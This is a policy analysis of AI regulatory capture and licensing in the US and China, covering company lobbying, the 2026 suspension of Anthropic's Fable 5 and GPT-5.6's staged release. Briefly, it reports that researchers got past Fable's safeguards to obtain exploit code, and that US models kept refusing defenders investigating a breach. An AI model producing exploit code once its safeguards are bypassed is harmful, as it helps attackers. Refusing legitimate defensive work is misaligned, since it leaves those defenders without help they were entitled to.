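OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, again called for mandatory federal rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments", and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This is closer to registration with a required test than to licensing. New entrants would have little to fear from it, because CAISI could neither refuse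 a release nor delay one past the deadline.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that the requirement would constrain companies only as far as CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every release. It also noted that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measured, which lets incumbents help write the standard. It warned that Congress could override (pre-empt) state laws on the same risks, as OpenAI wanted, years before CAISI was able to carry out its role.

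One provision does resemble a licence, because it would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. If CAISI fell behind on evaluations, a new company could presumably still sell to the public on schedule, but it would have to wait to sell to the government while competitors with evaluated models did so.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national requirements before Congress adjourned and endorsed four more California bills. Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Lehane wrote that the national rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should avoid "weakening competition,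 entrenching incumbents, or driving innovation overseas".

That wording addresses almost every objection critics raised in 2023, but it is less clear about companies just behind the frontier. Lehane writes, fairly, that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. The best open models would still have to fall above or below a capability threshold.

### Anthropic and David Sacks

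Anthropic has been friendlier to state laws. In July 2024 it asked legislators to change SB 1047, including by dropping a planned state agency and most enforcement before harm occurs. They adopted many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a narrower California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

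On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

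The first half of the reply is strong, because SB 53 requires paperwork from a few rich companies and lets all of them release what they like. The second half has the same weakness as Altman's 2023 reply, because customers are not competitors.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)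 reported that in August Sacks repeated his claim that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

The thresholds don't fit that description well. A small company could train a model as capable as Claude and stay exempt if its revenue and research budget were low enough. An entrant on the scale of xAI would soon be covered, but it could afford to comply. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai makes a more measured criticism than Sacks does. It argues that Anthropic's proposals cannot be separated entirely from its commercial interests, because a reputation for safety helps the company with investors and in a crowded market. A company can profit from that reputation whether or not Congress passes a law.

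### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Critics thought the bill was much weaker than the framework.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent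 evaluators, and would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

The evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected the evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's own framework had called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators.

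Sacks's theory predicts rules too strict for competitors to meet, but the check in this draft was cheap and any entrant could buy it, so it would do very little to keep competitors out. Anthropic instead stood to gain protection from the government, since the draft also overrode some state laws and barred other officials from suspending a model. Hashim thought the company was protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

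Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino promised to rewrite the language on state laws, said the damage thresholds came from existing Californian law, and defended the role of the courts as a guard against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that the company's position was unchanged, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

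### What the opponents stand to gain

The companies that warn about capture also have interests. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, profits when the start-ups it invests in do. Ramaswamy and Perault still make a serious case on competition. They cite a US government review which found that open-weight models would "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". They also argue that early talk of licences and bans put American developers off publishing their weights, which helped China take the lead in open models. If so, the proposals set the United States back even though no licence requirement came into force. They offer little evidence for this, and American companies had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

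The firm has also invested in OpenAI, so it does not side only with entrants. In 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first funders of Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favoured strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

Meta, which was giving away the weights of its Llama models, had more to lose from SB 1047 than OpenAI did, and also opposed it. Meta is not a small challenger, though. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so its business suffers when a rule reduces the number of companies training models or closes off foreign buyers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever having said this. In written testimony for the May 2025 hearing, CoreWeave,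 a young company that rents out computing power, complained about differing state and federal rules and said such uncertainties "disproportionately affect newer entrants" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*).

### An alleged agreement to slow down

In September 2026 the leading companies were accused of restricting competition by agreement rather than through legislation. Lehane's post had promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and on shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Nine days later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers alleged the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver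 so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement, which American courts do not infer merely because competitors say or do similar things. Even a real agreement would not entrench the four companies, since developers outside it could use the time to catch up.

Antitrust law treats lobbying differently from private agreements between competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), railway companies had campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to seek legislation jointly, even if they hope to destroy a rival. Four AI companies that privately agreed to delay their models could therefore be liable, but the same four could lawfully ask Congress to impose the delay on everyone. A statute would be legally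 safer than a private agreement both for an incumbent that wanted less competition and for one that sincerely wanted to slow down.

### Why a leader can gain from weak rules as well as strict ones

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried less about licences than about weak rules. Their main concern was that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The table gives the channels of influence they named most often.

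| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials deferring to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The counts measure how many experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works. Most of these channels would work as well for a company that wants strict rules as for one that wants none.

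Whether a leading AI company should prefer a strict federal licence or a weak federal rule depends on where its closest competitor is. Suppose, with invented figures, that state laws cost the leader $40 million a year and that a competitor is about to take $300 million of its annual profit. Congress can replace the state laws with a strict licence, which costs the leader $100 million a year and shuts out any competitor it covers, or with a weak rule, which costs $5 million a year and shuts out nobody.

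| The competitor is | Leader's yearly gain from a strict licence | Leader's yearly gain from a weak rule |
|---|---|---|
| American, so the licence reaches it | $240 million | $35 million |
| Foreign and out of reach | −$60 million | $35 million |

A purely selfish company would thus have wanted licences in 2023, when its visible competitors were American, and weak federal rules after DeepSeek's release in 2025. OpenAI's record up to June 2026 roughly fits this pattern, apart from its fight against SB 1047. But the record would look much the same if OpenAI had told each Congress what it wanted to hear. Lehane's explanation, that the models became more dangerous, also accounts for the return to mandatory rules at least as well.

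A company acting only out of self-interest would also ask for export licences on chips, which might restrain foreign competitors that domestic licences cannot reach. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks Washington to strengthen export controls and close their loopholes, but would give CAISI no power to block an American model. Together, these proposals would protect American developers from Chinese competitors without affecting competition among the Americans. A company unconcerned with its own profits might ask for the same thing if it feared what China's government would do with the technology.

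## US government control of model releases in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring a licence for frontier models. But for about four weeks in June and July, the Trump administration strongly influenced who could use the best American models. It relied on an export order, private requests and a programme it described as voluntary. Critics on both the left and the right called this licensing.

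This reversed Donald Trump's earlier policy. He had begun his second term by revoking Joe Biden's order that told AI companies to test their models and share the results with the government. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the reversal to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given a preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. By May the White House was opposing the company's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI had meanwhile agreed to show the government their models early.

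### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted, using a classified test of hacking ability. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14.

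Under section 3(c) of the order, officials cannot cite section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. But they keep whatever powers other laws already give them, as section 5 confirms. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has heavy safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US government barring all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend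 access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The letter legally imposed a licence requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, identifies it as an "is informed" notice, which the department can use to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The essay argues that these probably do not cover people who only send prompts to a model, because they never receive its weights or code and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and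 that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the Chinese Kimi series. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

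The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

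By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to its most advanced future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before Anthropic's models were available again, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

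OpenAI complied on 26 June. It sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

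CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation office, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* of 8 July 2026 reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

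### The August framework and the September accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. People briefed on the meetings described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August 2026, the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, and probably many companies with less advanced systems.

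During the 30-day review, a developer is supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. These measures would partly address Salvador's concern that developers could use models internally without approval.

The newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September. (Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence".) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord.

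The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies then accepted. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company outside the accord can release a model without taking any of these steps, so the accord itself creates no barrier to entry.

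### Whether this amounts to licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It says the president now decides what standards the best models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, all without explicit authority from Congress. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main point is that the directive is an implicit threat, so a developer who receives a "voluntary" request knows what might follow a refusal.

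Some people on the right agree. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had warned in 2023 about licensing and open models, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

The administration denies that companies need its permission to release models. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios in July, adding that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company. The official's further claim that the June order bars mandatory licensing overstates section 3(c). But a week earlier, Lutnick had written in a post quoted by GovConWire that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

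| Measure | Did the developer need permission? | Could officials refuse or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | No | No |
| Directive of 12 June | Yes, to serve any foreign national | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Not by law, though OpenAI waited | No formal power, but officials commented on customers |
| August framework | No, according to people briefed on it | No formal power reported |
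| Accord of 29 September | No | No |

Only the directive was a licence in the full sense, and it lasted 18 days. Whether the rest counts as licensing depends on whether OpenAI could have refused. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that is right, Anthropic received a binding order after resisting a request, while OpenAI agreed to a request and received no such order. Two cases are little evidence, and the administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Still, a sensible executive at any other AI company would probably have drawn the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress.

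### Effects on leading companies and their challengers

The controls hurt the leading companies first. Anthropic lost its best product three days after launch, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove thought the risk of another shutdown could hurt the sale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout, but OpenAI then had to hold back its new model for 13 days. Smaller companies escaped the controls because they had no models powerful enough to attract the government's attention.

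A rule that delays only the leaders gives followers time to catch up, though 18 days is short compared with a lag of two to seven months.

Giving the US government early access to models could favour the leading companies in the longer term. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that early access can act as a moat, because it helps a company win government contracts and because being a trusted partner has commercial value. The paper cites no contract won this way, but the argument is plausible, since an agency choosing between two models would have reason to prefer the one that government colleagues had already tested.

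Anthropic ended the Fable dispute by promising the government dedicated research teams and a "significant compute allocation", and OpenAI could afford to station experts in Washington. If officials come to expect this from everyone, a start-up will have trouble matching it.

Anthropic is also drafting an industry standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The draft is easier on new entrants than one might expect from rules written by incumbents, because a jailbreak scores low if widely available tools can already do the same thing. A company just behind the frontier would therefore rarely have a serious one. Responding to jailbreaks is the costly part, and Anthropic is setting up a team to watch for reports day and night.

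The approved lists also affected competition among AI's users. For four days in June, only the more than 100 approved organisations could use Mythos 5 to look for holes in their software. A small security firm that was left off the list while a larger competitor was on it could fairly complain, even if it lost little in four days.

The evidence on start-ups that build models consists mostly of fears. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller developers expect the framework to steer customers towards closed models with the government's apparent approval. She names no start-up that has lost a customer or missed a launch date because of it. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. However, Fortune (2026) reported that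 "a variety of smaller companies" attended the briefing on 4 August.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Nolan reports one view that the exclusion of open models could help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, and another that it could hurt them, because their models can't earn the government's approval. Even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

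Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so China would get most of any advantage from the exclusion. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of Brookings said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at a lobbying firm, replied in effect that a voluntary scheme was never going to bind Chinese developers, and that the government was still deciding separately whether to restrict use of their models.

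In a letter of 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI company on an American trade blacklist roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable and Mythos. This is the strongest claim of a Chinese gain. The rise suggests that some investors expected the company to benefit, but a share price can jump for many reasons, and the letter gives no figures for customers who switched.

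The senators' other example involves an actual user. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, that company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones kept refusing to help. The refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, so the government's orders were at most a partial cause. But the filter that Anthropic built to get Fable back makes such refusals more common. If approval depends on stricter safeguards, the approved model becomes less useful to defenders, and a foreign competitor with looser safeguards can win them over without improving its model.

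### Allied users and governments

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, treating British and French citizens the same as Chinese citizens, although the rule the department cited concerned military-intelligence users in a short list of hostile or suspect countries. Axios reported that the loss of access had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies. The list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign Glasswing partners.

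European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in mid-June. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. RUSI expects the lasting response to be a stronger push for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and computing power that a foreign government cannot switch off. The European Commission had just announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes European AI tools and a proposal for more computing infrastructure. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems and Babcock had announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model.

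These plans were almost certainly in preparation before 12 June, so the cut-off can at most have strengthened the case for them. RUSI expects poorer countries to rely more on open models, but its examples from those countries almost certainly predate the cut-off too. Chile's president announced the regional model Latam-GPT in February. RUSI also mentions that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Qwen was the most downloaded family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The interruption, which lasted less than three weeks, gave governments a good reason to want a model they could keep using, but it did not cause Qwen's popularity.

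These controls give the United States a security advantage, at least while American models are ahead of everyone else's. American agencies and companies had a short period with a powerful cyber model that allies could not use, and under the June order the US government can see new models before any other government does.

But losing access to a finished model doesn't prevent a country from building its own, as losing access to chips might. It leaves the cost of the model (K in the earlier formula) unchanged, and it gives local developers customers who would otherwise have bought American models. The main exception is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has often accused DeepSeek and other foreign companies of doing this with its models. A lasting ban on foreign users would make distillation harder, but American companies would also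 lose the foreign customers who help pay for the next model.

### Secret criteria and the lack of appeal

The secrecy is partly justified. If the NSA published its test of hacking ability, developers could train their models to stay just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what the agency worries about. But the order classifies only the test and the threshold. When Axios asked about the rest, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

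According to Axios' *Scoop* of 9 September 2026, selected companies received a draft of the White House AI framework and sent back changes. They then saw the final version at the August meeting but could not scan or photograph it, so they are working from memory. They still have a large advantage over a start-up that has only read about the framework in the press. Also on 9 September, more than two dozen groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

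The invented example from the start shows why the lack of published criteria could matter more than the 30-day wait. A guaranteed one-month wait would cut the company's expected revenue from $700 million to $665 million, still far above its costs of $520 million. The company would stay out only if it also saw more than a 22% risk of refusal. Published criteria would let its engineers estimate that risk before it spent the money. Otherwise investors have to guess, and they will probably guess a lower risk for a company that officials already know.

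A company that receives an order has few ways to contest it. Section 5(c) of the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and the senators had to ask the administration what notice, rebuttal or appeal it offered. Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, but the department lifted it a week later. The directive had lasted 18 days, and an order that short can harm a company before a judge rules on it.

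The lack of safeguards also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who holds back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Nobody has shown that this happened. But Anthropic complained that applying the standard behind the directive to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", and without published criteria outsiders cannot tell whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way. The lack of safeguards could also let an unscrupulous company take a competitor's product off the market with a well-timed security report. The shutdown followed a report from Amazon, which develops its own models. There is no sign that Amazon meant to hurt Anthropic, and it had something to lose because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

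RUSI fears that the government will gain control over the companies, a different kind of capture from the one Stigler described. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates alone and has little leverage, especially if an agency has already called it a security risk. Such a system protects whichever companies are on good terms with the administration, and these may change after the next election. A statute could at least set fixed criteria and allow appeals. The senators asked for a statute, and one of them, Adam Schiff, later proposed the MONITOR Act, which would make approval a legal requirement.

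## Approval of AI services in China and India

China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023, so it offers a much longer record than the 18-day American directive. When the rule took effect, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, were both less than a year old. Both have since become leading developers, which is evidence against the claim that approval regimes keep newcomers out.

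### What China's rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot or image generator. Companies and universities can develop generative AI and use it internally without filing, so a training run needs no permit. The measures set no threshold for computing power or company size.

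In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, makes the decision, working through provincial offices. Officially, the procedure is only a filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, describes two scholars' disagreement about what that means. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model.

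Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, gives an account that mostly supports Sheehan. A company sets up test accounts so that officials, or agencies working for them, can question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. One lawyer said that it isn't really possible to fail, but a company can repeat this process for a long time. Because its product stays off the market in the meantime, the filing is in effect a release licence.

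China's approval process for AI services began as a lighter requirement. Under a 2022 rule for recommendation algorithms, companies could file up to ten working days after launch. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, uses this history to warn that an American review of new models would also grow into a licence. He is right that the Chinese requirement grew, since the article of the Interim Measures that requires filing does not mention a power to refuse. His further claim, that such rules can become a bottleneck for AI development, is harder to reconcile with what Chinese developers have achieved.

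China's tests are mainly about political content. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, describes a draft national standard of May 2024 that listed 31 risks and set the strictest tests for politically sensitive material. A developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to refuse more than 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions because provincial offices often wanted more than the standard required. An earlier version had told developers to pay attention to long-term dangers such as self-replication and biological weapons, but the May 2024 draft left these out. The final standard came into force in November 2025.

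A developer can prepare for such tests with filters and lists of banned words. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon would be harder to design and perhaps harder to pass, so a safety licence might exclude more companies than the Chinese licence has.

### How many services China has approved

The number of approved services has grown almost twentyfold since the end of 2023. The figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) for the first two years; MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026); Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026); and, for October, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The last column counts applications that only call an approved model; local offices register these separately.

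| Date | Approved services (total) | Applications built on them (total) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC approved 238 services in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Guha and colleagues feared that applications would overwhelm a licensing office, and one of Bit Wise's lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up. It has approved more services every year since, but the figures don't include the number of applicants still waiting.

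Press reports named 11 organisations in the first batch of approvals, at the end of August 2023. Six were large or established companies: Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek. Two were state-backed research institutes, and three were start-ups: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Baichuan, which was less than five months old. Incumbents had no head start over these three. But *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 entries in China's AI registers, finds that Zhipu and MiniMax filed nearly a year before most other start-ups.

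Most of the first companies approved also helped to write the rules for later applicants. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published in February 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists eight of those 11 organisations among its drafters, including all three start-ups. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are not listed, had to satisfy a standard that their competitors had helped to draft, and both did.

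### Why DeepSeek and Moonshot could rise

One explanation is that any company that met the content rules could enter the market. Moonshot's history supports this, since it first became popular in China in 2024 with Kimi, a closed chatbot of the kind that needs approval. The CAC sets no maximum number of services, and a company's ability to filter political content has little to do with its size or age. By April 2025, roughly 2,000 companies were offering generative AI to the Chinese public, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries in the registers while DeepSeek and Moonshot had three each, mostly because Alibaba has more apps and subsidiaries.

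The freedom to train without a permit probably matters more for DeepSeek. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded the research, so DeepSeek could develop models without needing revenue from a public product. American limits on chip sales to China hindered its research far more than the CAC did.

DeepSeek and, later, Moonshot also published their weights. The Interim Measures regulate services and don't mention publishing weights, and Qian notes that operations abroad fall outside the system. A developer in Berlin could use DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, regardless of whether the CAC had approved it. In China, open weights shifted much of the paperwork to the companies that offered the model to the public. Qian finds a surge of newly approved deployments about three months after R1 appeared, which is consistent with a review time of two to three months for existing models.

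But open weights can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek and Moonshot both run chatbots in China and filed them, and Moonshot's Kimi was well known before the company published a leading open model. Open release better explains DeepSeek's quick rise to fame abroad than how the company learned to build good models.

Another reason, Qian's data suggest, is that companies seldom need approval twice. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single register entry, as do the successive versions of Kimi. The draft standard called for a new assessment after "important" updates but did not define the term. Officials stay in touch with companies after launch and may check new versions informally, but the registers show little sign that each new model has to wait again.

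This ought to favour incumbents, just as an exemption for a product's successors would. An approved company can release its next model at once, while a newcomer waits two to five months for its first approval. That delay is comparable to Kimi's lag behind the best closed model, which is about three months. DeepSeek and Moonshot were able to withstand the initial wait, and afterwards they had the same advantage as other approved companies.

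The company in the invented example at the start of the report could also afford a short approval process. Its expected revenue of $700 million would fall to $632 million after a two-month delay and $542 million after five months, still more than the $500 million cost of the model plus a small filing fee. After a year of failed attempts, it would fall to $378 million, and the company would not enter the market. On these numbers, a release licence does little harm to entry if approval is nearly certain and takes less than half a year.

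The strongest of these explanations seems to be that China required no permit for training, though it also helped that most serious developers could pass the release test. The Chinese record is therefore decent evidence that a country can license the release of AI services and still get new frontier developers, but it is almost no evidence about licences for training. It also can't show that the regime was harmless, because there might have been more companies like DeepSeek without it.

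### Costs to small companies

Those missing companies would be hard to find, because the CAC publishes only its approvals. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the news outlet 36Kr that only about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the process by May 2024. That figure may make the process look stricter than it is, because 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

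ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* provides the best evidence on cost. Its author posed as a student start-up and asked vendors on Taobao, a shopping site, to handle a filing. They quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000). The application can include a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and a five-person team faces the same requirements as Alibaba. For a team with only a few months of money left, the wait could be a bigger problem than the fee. If an application fails, reapplying could extend the process to about a year.

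Some companies receive rewards worth many times what they spent on the licence, so its cost to them (L in the formula) is negative. Qian reports that dozens of cities pay one-time rewards of ¥500,000 to ¥5 million for a filed model, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from ¥2 million to ¥5 million between 2023 and 2025. ChinaTalk warns against counting on this money, since many programmes require a minimum model size or local incorporation, or award funds competitively. Requirements like these favour companies that already have a large model.

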